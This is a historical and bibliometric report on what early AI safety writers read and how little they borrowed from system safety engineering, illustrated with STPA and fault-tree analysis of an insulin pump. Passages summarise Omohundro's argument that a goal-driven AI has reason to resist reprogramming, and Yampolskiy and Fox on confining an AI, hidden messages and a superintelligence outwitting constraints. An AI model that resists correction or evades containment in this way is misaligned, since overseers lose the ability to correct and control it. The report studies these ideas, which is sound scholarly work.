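# Disciplinary backgrounds and citation habits of early AI safety researchers

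## System safety engineering and what citations can show

AI safety researchers try to keep AI systems, especially very capable ones, from causing serious harm. The field took shape between about 2000 and 2023, and most of the people who built it came from machine learning, mathematics, philosophy or the rationalist community. Members of that community, a network around the websites Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, taught one another about probability, cognitive bias and decision theory, largely outside universities. System safety engineering is about forty years older. Its practitioners find, remove and control hazards across a whole system, including its people and organisations, from design to the end of use.

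AI safety grew up beside system safety engineering, a discipline that already had textbooks, standards and a professional society. This section asks what early AI safety researchers read of that discipline, and whether those who read it adopted its methods or only its vocabulary. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, thought a scan of the AI literature was enough to show that its writers had yet to absorb the older field's lessons. He may well be right, but that is an impression, and reference lists let a reader check it. Checking requires some idea of what a safety engineer's method looks like in practice, and a realistic view of what a citation proves.

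### Origins, training and workplaces

Aircraft designers once worked largely by trial and error. They built an aircraft using the best knowledge they had, flew it until something went wrong, fixed the problem and flew it again. This method, called fly-fix-fly, worked best with aircraft that flew low and slowly, according to *The History of System Safety*. It was no use for nuclear weapons or space travel, which had to be safe the first time.

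NASA's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013) recounts that the US Air Force had typically blamed accidents on pilot error, but this could not explain the explosions of early liquid-fuelled missiles, which had no pilots. Investigators traced a large percentage of these losses to design, operations and management. Minuteman, an intercontinental missile, then became the first weapon with a formal system safety programme in its contract. A general military standard for such programmes followed on 15 July 1969, and the US Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977) is its first revision.

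People learn system safety engineering partly from books, but books alone don't make them proficient. *An Introduction to System Safety Engineering*, by Nancy Leveson of MIT, teaches the classical foundations together with systems theory. AI researchers would eventually cite her work more than any other safety engineer's. In *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, Thomas (2024) warned newcomers to a workshop on one of her methods that his short tutorials were not training classes, and that proficiency takes practice with a qualified instructor.

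In *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) thank readers of early drafts at Boeing, Ford, General Motors, Embraer, FedEx, the US Air Force, a university medical centre in San Diego and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, among others. The list, which includes no AI laboratory, gives some idea of where the method's users work.

### Losses, hazards and the older analyses

Safety engineers use "loss" and "hazard" in narrow senses. A loss is an outcome that stakeholders want to prevent, such as a death, an injury, a failed mission or a leak of sensitive information. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case environmental conditions. Leveson and Thomas illustrate the difference with a nuclear power plant. Whether a release of radioactive material kills anyone depends on the wind and the location of the nearest city. Engineers control neither of these,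 but they do control the release, so the release is the hazard. "Brake failure" is not a hazard in this sense, because it concerns one part and is only a possible cause of a hazard. "Aircraft in flight" is not a hazard either, even though every air crash starts from that state, because aircraft are meant to fly.

In ordinary English, a hazard is anything dangerous, so an author can use the word throughout a paper without drawing any of these distinctions.

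A hazard analysis is any set procedure for finding hazards and their causes before an accident happens. An insulin pump is a useful example because it is small and analyses of it have already been published. In *A hazard analysis for a generic insulin infusion pump* (2010), researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration chose pumps because the design has the right degree of complexity and because regulators keep having trouble with them. A pump might have a glucose sensor, software that calculates the dose, a motor that pushes a syringe, and an alarm. Too much insulin makes the patient's blood glucose drop, which can cause confusion, convulsions and, at worst, death.

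Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works forward from the parts. The analyst lists the sensor, motor, syringe and alarm, asks how each could fail, and follows the effects of each failure through the system. Fault tree analysis works backward from an unwanted event, here an overdose that nobody notices, to combinations of causes joined with AND and OR. The US Air Force commissioned fault tree analysis to prevent accidental missile launches, according to a history poster from TU Delft. Hospitals now use both methods. The *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* found eleven studies that used fault trees, nine of which also used FMEA.

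An analyst can also use a fault tree to calculate how often an accident is likely to happen. Suppose, using invented figures, that the sensor reads far too high on one day in 1,000 and the alarm fails on one day in 100. If the unnoticed overdose requires both failures, and they are independent, it happens on 1/1,000 × 1/100 of days, or one day in 100,000.

The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, but a mobile phone beside the bed might disturb the sensor and the alarm at the same moment. Leveson and Thomas describe a real case in which the maker of some lithium-ion aircraft batteries had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks.

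### Safety as a control problem

Besides faulting the arithmetic of the older analyses, Leveson objects that they treat an accident as a chain of failures, when some accidents involve no failure at all. The loss of the Mars Polar Lander is the kind of example she is best known for. Sensors on the legs were meant to signal touchdown so that the software could cut the descent engines. They also produced false signals as the legs unfolded, which engineers expected but the software requirements left out. The software registered a landing and shut the engines down 40 metres above the surface. The sensors had behaved as expected, and the software had met its requirements.

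Her alternative is an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). It treats safety as a control problem, in which a controller has to keep the system's behaviour within certain constraints and a loss follows when control is inadequate. The controller may be a program, a pilot, a manager or a regulator. Each issues control actions, gets feedback, and keeps an internal picture of the state of what it controls. Failures of parts still matter, as one of several ways to lose control.

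STAMP is a set of assumptions about how accidents happen. Its accompanying procedure, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), has four steps. The analyst identifies the losses and hazards, draws the control structure, determines when each control action would be unsafe, and works out what could cause those unsafe actions.

For the pump, the loss is the patient's death or injury. *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* (Blauw, Keith-Hynes and colleagues, 2016) names overdosing and underdosing as the main hazards in automated insulin delivery. *Electromagnetic Hazard Analysis Technique based on System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Gonzalez-Atienza, Vanoost and colleagues) applies STPA to a pump and lists nearly the same pair, called over-infusion and under-infusion, along with other hazards such as a silent alarm. Whether the patient has skipped lunch or gone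 for a run is part of the surroundings, like the wind at the nuclear plant.

The control structure for a toy version is one loop. The dosing software is the controller, the patient's blood glucose is what it controls, and the sensor supplies the feedback. The control action is "give insulin". A control action can be unsafe in four ways, and the analyst has to try all of them:

| How the action is unsafe | In the pump | Hazard |
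|---|---|---|
| Not given | The software gives no insulin while the patient's glucose is high and rising | Under-infusion |
| Given when it should not be | The software gives insulin while the patient's glucose is already low | Over-infusion |
| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The software gives a mealtime dose hours after the meal, when glucose is falling again | Over-infusion |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The software keeps the infusion running after the full dose has gone in | Over-infusion |

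Leveson and Thomas call these four categories provably complete. Roughly, the controller either fails to give the action or gives one that is wrong for the situation, comes at the wrong moment, or lasts the wrong length of time. They put a wrong amount or direction under the second category.

Every entry in the table includes a situation, because whether giving insulin is safe depends on the situation. It must be the actual situation, as in the unsafe control action "gives insulin while glucose is low." An explanation, such as "gives insulin because the sensor reads too high," belongs in the fourth step.

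To get a safety constraint, turn the entry round. From the second row: the dosing software must not give insulin while the patient's blood glucose is below 70 mg/dL. (The figure is where Gonzalez-Atienza and colleagues start to speak of hypoglycaemia. A real project would have clinicians settle it.)

The fourth step is to look for ways the software could break the constraint even when every part is working. The software relies on a sensor reading of blood glucose, which may lag behind the actual level. Interference could also cause a violation. Gonzalez-Atienza and colleagues retell a report from February 2006 in which a patient's phone rang and a nurse saw that an infusion pump for a different drug was set to 120 ml an hour instead of the prescribed 20. The nurse caught it within a minute. One remedy they suggest is a feedback signal for the dose the syringe has actually injected. This new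 design requirement came from filling in a table and asking why the constraint might be broken.

A method requires the analyst to fill in every item, including those that seem pointless. A sentence like "powerful AI needs a firm hand on the controls" could be sound advice, but it doesn't specify a controller, its possible actions, or the situations in which an action becomes dangerous, so nobody could use it to find a missing feedback signal in a pump.

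The evidence that STPA finds more problems than rival methods is thinner than its reputation suggests. The best comparison Leveson cites in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* concerns one fertiliser plant. The other method was HAZOP, which looks for deviations from intended operation and has been standard in the chemical industry for decades. Both teams had members with over a decade's experience in their own method. The HAZOP team worked before the plant began operating, and produced 436 actions but missed a requirement behind a later hydrogen fire. The STPA team worked after the fire, but its members knew nothing about it and had only information from before the plant started up. With less than half the people and less than half the time, they anticipated the causes. The result is impressive, but it comes from a single plant, and Leveson, who reports it, invented STPA. She also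 writes that very few scientific comparisons exist, and calls HAZOP a very powerful technique. Safety engineers do not all agree on which methods an outsider should have borrowed.

### Terms that come without a worksheet

AI researchers also picked up less procedural ideas, such as the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. For the pump, the top claim might be that it is safe enough for adults with type 1 diabetes to use at home. Below that would be a claim for each hazard, supported by the STPA tables, test results and maintenance records. A known weakness of safety cases is that the author sets out to reach a particular conclusion. According to Leveson, the inquiry into the 2006 crash of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in Afghanistan concluded that the assurance work had concentrated on showing the aircraft was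 safe when it should have looked for what was unsafe about it.

The term "normal accident" comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow. He argued that people should expect accidents in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and are tightly coupled, so that trouble in one part spreads quickly to the next. He called these accidents normal because they are a property of the system, not because they are frequent. High reliability organisations run hazardous operations with few serious accidents, and researchers study how they do it. The usual example is air traffic control. These researchers are much more hopeful than Perrow, who thought good management could do only so much to make some technologies safe.

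Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a model of a system satisfies a stated specification, comes from computer science, and safety engineers also use it. It would have been little help with the Mars Polar Lander, because the specification itself was flawed.

Because of these differences, researchers who borrow STPA can be expected to produce a table, but it would be unfair to expect one from researchers who borrow from Perrow, since they have mostly borrowed a way of thinking.

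### What counting can and cannot show

Bibliometric studies, which examine a literature through its papers, authors, references or wording, mostly rely on a few techniques. The simplest is to count references. A researcher might take fifty AI safety papers, sort every item in their reference lists by discipline, and report the shares. The count is useful because anyone can repeat it, and it shows which works the authors chose to cite. It doesn't show why they chose them or how closely they read them. The sorting also requires judgment. A paper on software faults in aircraft could go under computer science or safety engineering, and when the numbers are small, a few such decisions can change the result.

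A co-authorship network has a dot for each author and a line between any two who have published together. Clusters of dots show groups who work together, and a person with lines into two clusters may connect different fields. The network doesn't show whose work an author has read. The pump analysis by Gonzalez-Atienza and colleagues has three authors from KU Leuven in Belgium and one from Philips Medical Systems, so the network would show a tie between a university and a company. It would show no tie from that paper to Leveson or MIT, although the whole procedure came from them.

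Text clustering ignores both authors and references and looks at the words. A program turns each text into a list of numbers, in the simplest version a count of every word, and groups texts whose lists are alike. A common measure of likeness between two lists $a$ and $b$ is the cosine of the angle between them,

$$\cos\theta = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|},$$

which comes to 1 when the texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 when they have no word in common. This is good for finding out whether two fields talk alike. It is bad at telling whether they mean the same thing. "Hazard", "control" and "failure" are ordinary words as well as technical ones, so two papers can land close together by accident. The opposite happens too. Leveson and Thomas settle on "loss" because different industries say "accident", "mishap" or "adverse event" for the same idea, and a crude word count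 would hold those industries apart.

Citations have their own problems, whichever technique uses them. Some citations are ceremonial, naming a famous book because papers on the subject always do. Others are negative. Dobbe cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, when complaining that work on "AI safety" has concentrated on the technical internals of the AI. A citation count would correctly record a link between system safety and AI safety, but would not show that the link is a criticism.

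Even experts sometimes cite the wrong source. In her 2026 article, Leveson cites a January 2007 report on BP's American refineries for the defects behind the 2010 Macondo blowout. Presumably she meant the official report on the oil spill, which is also in her reference list. The mistake is no reason to think she hasn't read about Macondo, and AI researchers deserve the same charity for an occasional odd reference.

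Citations also miss some of what people read. Leveson and Thomas say they left references to other work out of their handbook because they were writing for practitioners. A reference count would find only a handful of footnotes and understate how much they had read. An engineer at Ford who uses the handbook every week may never publish a paper, so her reading wouldn't appear in citations either.

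Citation databases can miss even a correct citation, because they cover journal articles best and system safety engineers record much of their knowledge elsewhere. The professional society's reading list, *System Safety Reference Documents*, opens with an Air Force handbook, several successive versions of the military standard and a handbook on software. Databases include books more often, but can list one book as two. The copyright page of Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* gives the date as 2011, but Leveson's later articles give 2012, so a program that doesn't account for this would split the book's citations between two entries.

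One missing citation is therefore almost no evidence of ignorance. Many missing citations across papers by different people are much stronger evidence, since it is unlikely that everyone read the safety engineers and forgot to cite them. But as with failures in a fault tree, the omissions may not be independent. If the researchers all trained in a field where people cite little besides recent conference papers, their omissions share a cause, and a hundred of them are not a hundred separate pieces of evidence. First-hand accounts of what people read can help show whether they knew the work.

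### Three levels of borrowing

How an author used a work is more informative than whether the author cited it. From here on, this report uses its own three-level scale. A mention names a concept from safety engineering. A method citation cites a work that sets out a procedure. Method use means the author carried out the procedure and showed the results.

Here are three invented sentences, from three imaginary papers about an insulin pump whose dosing software has learned its rules from data.

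The sentence "Like any safety-critical device, a learned dosing policy presents hazards that designers must control" is only a mention of system safety engineering. The vocabulary is right, and the author may know much more than it shows, but someone who had read nothing on the subject could have written it.

"Designers could look for unsafe doses with STPA, following the procedure in the *STPA Handbook*" is a method citation. It points readers to the procedure's four steps and shows that the author knows they exist, but nobody has carried them out yet. This level also includes an author who cites *Engineering a Safer World* only for the remark that safety is a control problem, because the book contains the procedure.

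"We applied STPA to the dosing policy and found nineteen unsafe control actions, set out below with the constraint that we derived from each." This counts as using the method if the paper does list all nineteen. A reader can then check whether the analyst considered all four ways that each control action could be unsafe, and look for a twentieth unsafe action.

Readers can also find mistakes in a published analysis. Gonzalez-Atienza and colleagues completed an STPA and published the results, but two entries contradict each other. In one, a falsely high glucose reading makes the pump deliver more insulin, and in a later one, the same false reading makes it deliver less. They also list as unsafe control actions some items that the handbook's rules class as causes of unsafe control actions. The paper still counts as method use because the scale records whether somebody did the analysis and showed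 it, not how well they did it.

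## What the first AI risk writers read, 2000 to 2012

Four people wrote much of the early case that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and none of them had trained as a safety engineer. Eliezer Yudkowsky is self-taught and never attended high school or university. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became MIRI. Nick Bostrom had a doctorate in philosophy and had also studied physics and computational neuroscience. *Existential Risks* (2002) lists his address as Yale's philosophy department. Steve Omohundro had a doctorate in physics and then worked in computer science. Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville whose early security research was on recognising people and malicious programs by their behaviour.

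### Thirty-six references

Yudkowsky (2006), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, set out the problem he called Friendly AI: how to build a powerful AI with motivations that its designers have chosen. When he released the draft, Yudkowsky announced it as the new standard introduction to the subject. It came out in 2008 in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book that Bostrom co-edited. The draft's reference list has 36 entries, which sort roughly like this:

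| Field | Entries | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| AI and computer science | 10 | Textbooks, popular books, neural networks, limits of computation |
| Future technology | 10 | Superintelligence, nanotechnology, copying brains into computers |
| Evolution | 6 | Natural selection and how it shaped the brain |
| Psychology and anthropology | 6 | Facial expressions, intelligence tests, creativity, traits common to all cultures |
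| Fiction and film | 2 | A robot story by Isaac Asimov, and *The Matrix* |
| Probability | 1 | A textbook by the physicist E. T. Jaynes |
| History | 1 | Richard Rhodes on the making of the atomic bomb |

A few of these placements are debatable. Evolutionary psychology, for instance, could go in either of two rows. But Yudkowsky's list contains no work on accidents, hazard analysis or safety engineering.

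Evolution and psychology fill a third of it because the mistake Yudkowsky most wanted to prevent was imagining an AI as a kind of person. He argued that if a bodily mechanism needs ten genes, and half the population carries each one independently, only one organism in 1,024 will have the whole mechanism, so natural selection can hardly favour it. Complex machinery therefore has to be common to a whole species, and people everywhere have the same basic emotions. They evolved to understand minds built like their own, and they expect familiar motives even from minds built quite differently. Yudkowsky recommended studying evolutionary biology as practice in dropping this habit, because biologists before the late 1960s had often predicted what evolution would do by asking what they would do in its place.

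The chapter also draws on engineering. Yudkowsky explains that civil engineers don't have to predict how any arbitrary structure will behave to say that a bridge will carry 30-ton vehicles. They choose a design they understand and leave a safety margin. Chip designers who can't issue a patch afterwards use machine-checked proofs. Later in the chapter, he tells AI designers to assume that the AI has full access to its own code and more or less unlimited power. A design that stays safe under those conditions should also stay safe under milder ones, as a bridge built for trucks will carry cars.

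A safety engineer would recognise this reasoning, since the definition of a hazard also assumes worst-case conditions in the surrounding environment. But Yudkowsky cites no engineering source for it. These passages count as mentions on the three-level scale.

The entry that comes nearest to a hazardous plant is Rhodes's history. Yudkowsky compares an AI that improves itself to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9994 further improvements, the process dies out after a total of about

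$$\frac{1}{1-0.9994} \approx 1{,}667$$

improvements. If each leads to 1.0006, the total has no limit. The second figure comes from the first nuclear reactor, where it was the number of neutrons that each neutron went on to produce. So Yudkowsky had read about physicists bringing a chain reaction under control, and what he took from it was a lesson about how suddenly growth can start.

Eliezer Yudkowsky anticipated the complaint that he had neglected the major works on his subject. He wrote that, as far as he could tell, "there are no existing major works to cite". That was close to the truth for AI catastrophe in January 2006. His literature search had turned up short, non-technical articles with no common reference except Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. But major works relevant to dangerous software did exist. Leveson had published *Safeware*, a textbook on system safety and computers,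 in 1995, and Perrow's *Normal Accidents* had been in print since 1984.

Yudkowsky knew that other fields had been forced to think about safety. He notes that the 1955 proposal for the first AI workshop left safety out, but that it came before thalidomide and Chernobyl. If someone had first proposed AI in 2006, he argues, people would have wanted to know exactly how the researchers were managing the risk. But he cites none of the work those other fields had done on managing risk.

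### A curriculum outside the universities

Yudkowsky thought the knowledge needed for Friendly AI already existed but was scattered across decision theory, evolutionary psychology, probability theory, evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology, information theory and AI. No university taught the combination. He left out safety engineering, which is more significant than its absence from a bibliography would be, because he was listing what a newcomer ought to study.

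Over the next few years he wrote much of the missing curriculum himself. He posted essays almost daily on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson, and in 2009 moved them to the new site LessWrong. Readers worked through the main series, known as the Sequences, argued in the comments and met in local groups. They commonly read, or at least referred to, Jaynes on probability, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky on errors of judgement, and John Tooby and Leda Cosmides on the evolved mind.

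One of Yudkowsky's best-known exercises gives an idea of the training. One woman in 100 at a routine screening has breast cancer. The test detects 80% of cancers, and also gives a positive result for 9.6% of women without cancer. How likely is it that a woman with a positive result has the disease? By Bayes' theorem,

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.8}{0.01 \times 0.8 + 0.99 \times 0.096} \approx 0.078,$$

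or about 8%. Most people guess far higher, because they overlook how rare the disease is. Students also learned that adding details to a story can only make it less probable, even when it makes the story more convincing. An AND gate in a fault tree follows the same rule, and anyone who had done these exercises could have learned to read a fault tree in an afternoon.

Rationalists tried to prevent errors by correcting the judgement of the person doing the thinking. Hazard analysts distrust that judgement, so they make the person fill in a table and have other people check it.

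Yudkowsky wrote a companion chapter for the same book and told readers to start with it. That chapter, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006), uses psychology roughly where it might have used accident research. Yudkowsky begins by arguing that few people would destroy the world on purpose, so if it happens it will probably be by mistake. In the published version, Yudkowsky (2008) calls the experimental study of reasoning errors highly relevant to anyone assessing such risks.

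Yudkowsky cites an accident investigation, the official report on the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after a rubber seal stiffened in the cold. He uses it to make a point about hindsight. The warnings about the seals look obvious now, but to prevent the disaster NASA would have had to act on every warning that looked equally serious at the time. This is a good point, and safety engineers make it too, but they would also ask who received the warnings and whether any of those people could stop a launch.

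AI risk writers were still drawing on psychology in 2012. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, written for the Singularity Institute, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) discussed which values to give a self-improving AI and drew their evidence from the psychology of motivation, moral psychology and neuroeconomics.

### Bostrom on trial and error

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. People learned to live with most dangers by trial and error. His examples range from wild animals and poisonous foods to Chernobyl and the 1984 pesticide plant leak in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. He argues that the usual approach of seeing what happens and limiting the damage won't work for existential risks, because nobody can learn from an extinction.

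The argument in this passage is nearly the same as the one against fly-fix-fly that gave rise to system safety engineering. By 2002, engineers had spent about forty years developing alternatives to fly-fix-fly, and they had studied Bhopal and Chernobyl as failures of design and management. Critics in 2026 would accuse Bostrom and Yudkowsky of treating AI as wholly new, and this passage is reasonable evidence for that charge.

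Bostrom can reply, though, that the Air Force's engineers could investigate missiles that had already exploded, whereas an existential catastrophe would leave nobody to investigate it. System safety engineering reduced the number of accidents its practitioners needed to learn from, but they always had some.

He tends to cite work on the subject of each scenario. He cites work on nanotechnology for its deliberate or accidental misuse, a report on a lethal mousepox virus for an engineered plague, and work on particle physics for accelerator disasters. The passage on "badly programmed superintelligence" is a single paragraph with eight references. It describes a machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a calculator to do so.

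Bostrom's page on nanotechnology accidents comes closer to safety engineering. To keep machines from replicating out of control, he says, engineers could avoid self-replication altogether, make the machines depend on a chemical that doesn't occur in nature, seal them in, or design them so that almost any mutation stops them working. A safety engineer would call the first eliminating the hazard and the others controlling it. Because responsible engineering can do so much, Bostrom worries less about accidents than about malice. He adds that military pressure may keep the engineering below that ideal, a point readers of Perrow would have wanted him to develop.

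### Omohundro's economics

Evolutionary theory told these writers that an AI need not have human motives. Economics suggested which motives it might have. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of almost any design will show certain tendencies unless their designers take care to counteract them. His premise is that a system that improves itself will come to behave like the rational agent of economic theory. Such an agent assigns a number $U(s)$, called a utility, to each possible outcome $s$, and picks the action $a$ that maximises

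$$\sum_s P(s \mid a)\, U(s),$$

the average utility of the outcomes, weighted by how probable the action makes them.

Suppose a system's utility is the number of theorems it proves. With invented figures, it expects to prove 1,000 next year if left alone, but only 10 if its engineers reprogram it to write poetry. It might enjoy writing poetry after the change, but it makes the choice with its present utilities, so it has a reason to prevent the change. Yudkowsky had made the same point about himself when he said he wouldn't knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers that people not die.

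The system in this story does exactly what its designers specified. No component fails, and the trouble comes from what the designers left out. The same was true of the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. In his chapter, Yudkowsky calls this philosophical failure, where designers successfully build the wrong thing, and distinguishes it from technical failure, where their code doesn't work as they think. Engineers and AI writers seem to have arrived separately at the idea that a system can work as specified and still go wrong.

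In 2007 economics also had a practical advantage over hazard analysis. An analyst who uses STPA needs at least a sketch of the system, with its controllers and control actions, and nobody had a credible sketch of a superintelligent machine. Omohundro's theory doesn't require one, because it applies to anything that pursues a goal competently. For the same reason, engineers can't use it to decide where to put a sensor.

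### "Safety engineering" by name

Yampolskiy borrowed the name of an engineering field for *Artificial intelligence safety engineering*, a paper he presented at a philosophy conference in October 2011. He argued that it was a mistake to let machines make ethical decisions or to give them rights. He proposed instead "a new science of safety engineering for intelligent artificial agents", and challenged researchers to develop systems that could prove themselves safe even while rewriting themselves. He and Joshua Fox, a research associate of the Singularity Institute, expanded the paper for a philosophy journal as *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, which is about AI at or above roughly human ability.

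Yampolskiy and Fox mainly propose that every generation of a self-improving AI should ideally give outside examiners a checkable proof that it and its next upgrade are safe. They admit that the mathematics is daunting, partly because of Löb's theorem. Suppose an AI will build a successor only if it can prove the successor safe, and the successor will act only on what it can prove by the same rules. To prove the successor safe, the first AI would have to prove that whatever those rules prove is true. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent system of this kind can't prove that about itself in general. MIRI later built part of its research agenda around this obstacle.

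As a stopgap, they discuss keeping the AI in sealed hardware and asking it only "safe questions". In one example, a scientist has two possible cures for cancer, each of which will take three years to test, and asks the AI which to try first. Humans devised both cures, so neither can be a trick by the AI. The answer fits into one bit per cure, which leaves little room for a hidden message. Bad advice would delay the cure by three years.

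That is careful reasoning about the worst case, and it illustrates the difference between safety thinking and a safety method. An STPA analyst would treat "ask the question" as a control action and look for situations in which it becomes unsafe. In one, a scientist has developed a candidate cure with help from the AI's earlier answers, so the AI has already influenced the cure. In another, a laboratory asks ten thousand such questions, each harmless by itself. Yampolskiy and Fox propose that experts review each question, but they give the experts no procedure for finding cases like these.

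The reference list has 89 entries. About 26 are on machine ethics and robot rights, the field the authors were attacking, and about 32 are on superintelligence and its dangers. Another five cover biometrics and related security work, four of them by Yampolskiy. The authors wrote or co-wrote 11 of the 89, and Yudkowsky seven. The list includes a LessWrong essay, a post from Overcoming Bias and a message to a futurists' mailing list alongside Hobbes and *Science*, so rationalist writing was being cited in academic philosophy by 2012.

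No entry in Yampolskiy and Fox's bibliography deals with hazard analysis, accident investigation or system safety. The closest are three papers by the computer scientist Diana Spears, two of which she published under earlier names, on using formal verification to assure the behaviour of adaptive agents. One of them appeared in a NASA series on systems and software engineering. Yampolskiy and Fox cite all three in a single sentence, as evidence that work in the area had begun. Counted generously, this is a method citation for formal verification. The paper only mentions system safety engineering, and it oddly presents this half-century-old discipline as a new field.

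When these writers did look for precedents in other dangerous work, they turned to biology and medicine. They cited the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on rules for containing genetically modified organisms, and they wanted review boards for AI research like those that approve medical experiments.

A missing citation proves little, but Yampolskiy and Fox also describe the people they want. Their "trained AI safety engineers" would know the AI's design, its confinement and the latest machine ethics. They call for decision theorists, neuroscientists and computer scientists "among other specialists". Conventional safety engineers may be among the others, but they aren't named. *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* (Yampolskiy 2012) surveys proposals from philosophy, mathematics, economics, computer science and robotics, a list that also leaves out safety engineering.

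### An agent that outthinks its designers

None of these writers explains why he left out the safety engineers. Judging by their arguments, it may have been because they were writing about an agent that could outthink its designers, and they took safety engineering, if they considered it at all, to be about parts that break. Yampolskiy and Fox come closest to saying this. They write that a safety mechanism for a superintelligent system cannot be a constraint on its behaviour, because the system could probably outwit any constraint, so it has to want to cooperate.

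This reason is strong against some of the engineers' tools. A clever saboteur inside the insulin pump, for example, would wait until the alarm is down and then falsify the sensor's reading, or disable both, so multiplying the two failure rates would no longer give the chance that both fail. STAMP doesn't depend on that calculation, but it does assume that a controller can keep the system within its constraints, which Yampolskiy and Fox deny.

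Security specialists, unlike most safety engineers, are used to dealing with intelligent opponents. Yampolskiy's reading in security therefore suited his problem better than reading about fault trees would have, and he continued to draw on the field. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) argues that ideas from cybersecurity can improve AI safety.

That reason does not cover every kind of failure the writers discuss. Yampolskiy and Fox warn that design errors multiply as a system grows more complex, that a single bug could void any guarantee of safety, and that faulty hardware or a short circuit might alter a component after the design is finished. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) traces the effects of such part failures, but they cite nothing on it.

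They also expect the early machines to be no smarter than people. They say confinement and expert review would reduce the risk at that stage, though neither would contain a superintelligence. During that stage, the standard objection to constraints doesn't apply, and the older discipline can teach a lot about how barriers and reviews fail in practice.

Yudkowsky opens his chapter by claiming that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. In the scenario he describes, researchers designing an AI keep adding algorithms that work, never learn how the combination works, and switch it on believing it will be friendly. The people who make these mistakes and those who might have stopped them are all human. Engineers and sociologists had been studying such people in missile programmes, chemical plants and control rooms since the 1960s. MIRI began interviewing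 some of these engineers in 2013.

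## Interviews with safety engineers and a mathematical research agenda, 2013 to 2015

Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, read about safety-critical software, interviewed people who built it, and published their answers on MIRI's blog. The interviews are strong evidence that the early field had at least heard of safety engineering. However, the research agenda MIRI published in late 2014 used almost none of this material.

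### Hazard analysis in a footnote

Muehlhauser started with transparency, meaning how easily people can look inside a system and see why it does what it does. In MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), he summarised what he took to be a common view. Engineers can gain some confidence in an opaque system by testing it, but a transparent one lets them use additional checks, such as mathematical proof. However, many of AI's most useful methods, including neural networks, are among the least transparent. People who want safe AI might therefore put extra effort into transparent methods and into making opaque ones easier to inspect.

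A system built from 200 logical rules may be easier to understand than a network of 200 linked probabilities, but he didn't know whether that would still be true with 100,000 of each.

Muehlhauser named eight uses of formal verification, including pacemakers, rail control and swarms of robots. He discussed hazard analysis most fully in a footnote quoting John Fox, who had worked on medical AI since the 1970s. Fox complained that hazard analysis, formal verification, testing and fault-tolerant design all require designers to predict the circumstances in which people will use the system. He thought this unrealistic because so many things can interact. Muehlhauser, MIRI's director, therefore knew about hazard analysis and a good objection to it by August 2013. He went on to pursue formal verification, although the same objection applies to it.

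### The safety engineer's complaint

Seven of nine specialists whom Muehlhauser interviewed worked on formal verification, programming languages or a closely related field. One of the seven was Kathleen Fisher of DARPA, the US military's research agency, whose interview MIRI (2014) published in January. The nine also included Fox and John Ridgway, the only one who had spent part of his career in systems safety engineering.

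In MIRI's interview *John Ridgway on safety-critical systems* (2014), Ridgway calls himself a humble, retired practitioner. He had worked on the safety case for a system that managed traffic on Britain's M42 motorway. Muehlhauser's six questions were mostly about philosophy and the psychology of judgement. None was about how Ridgway did his analyses, so the interview offers little help with writing a safety case.

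Ridgway complained about over-engineered fault trees full of probabilities that came from "expert" opinion (the quotation marks are his). Engineers can count how often a valve sticks, but new software may have no failures on record to count, in which case the probability is a guess. If each of the two failure rates in the insulin pump's fault tree could be ten times too high or too low, the combined estimate of one day in 100,000 could be anything from one day in 1,000 to one in 10 million.

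He wanted safety engineers to learn about cognitive bias, decision theory and Bayesian methods. His employer's training covered none of these subjects, and he couldn't interest his colleagues in them. Rationalists had been teaching one another the same subjects for years, so the one safety engineer in the group was recommending that his profession read what MIRI's readers had already read. His criticism of safety engineers is fair, but it probably led few mathematicians to study fault trees.

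### Proofs about the wrong thing

The verification specialists were frank about the limits of their methods. André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon University had built KeYmaera, a program for proving facts about machines in which software controls physical motion. In MIRI's *André Platzer on Verifying Cyber-Physical Systems* (2014), he says KeYmaera exposed two subtle flaws in the controllers of a robot for skull-base surgery, although the developers had followed best practice and scrutinised the controllers.

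His best story is about a mobile robot that kept away from narrow doorways, which frustrated the researchers who tried it out until they saw why. Their model let obstacles move anywhere, so one might speed around a corner that the robot couldn't see past. Nobody had programmed in that danger. It emerged from the proof, which therefore served part of the purpose of a hazard analysis.

The proof could reveal the danger only because the model already allowed obstacles to move. Platzer warned that if the model is wrong, engineers get a "true, undeniable proof, which just does not apply to reality". He therefore separated verification, which means checking whether engineers built the system right, from validation, which means checking whether they built the right system.

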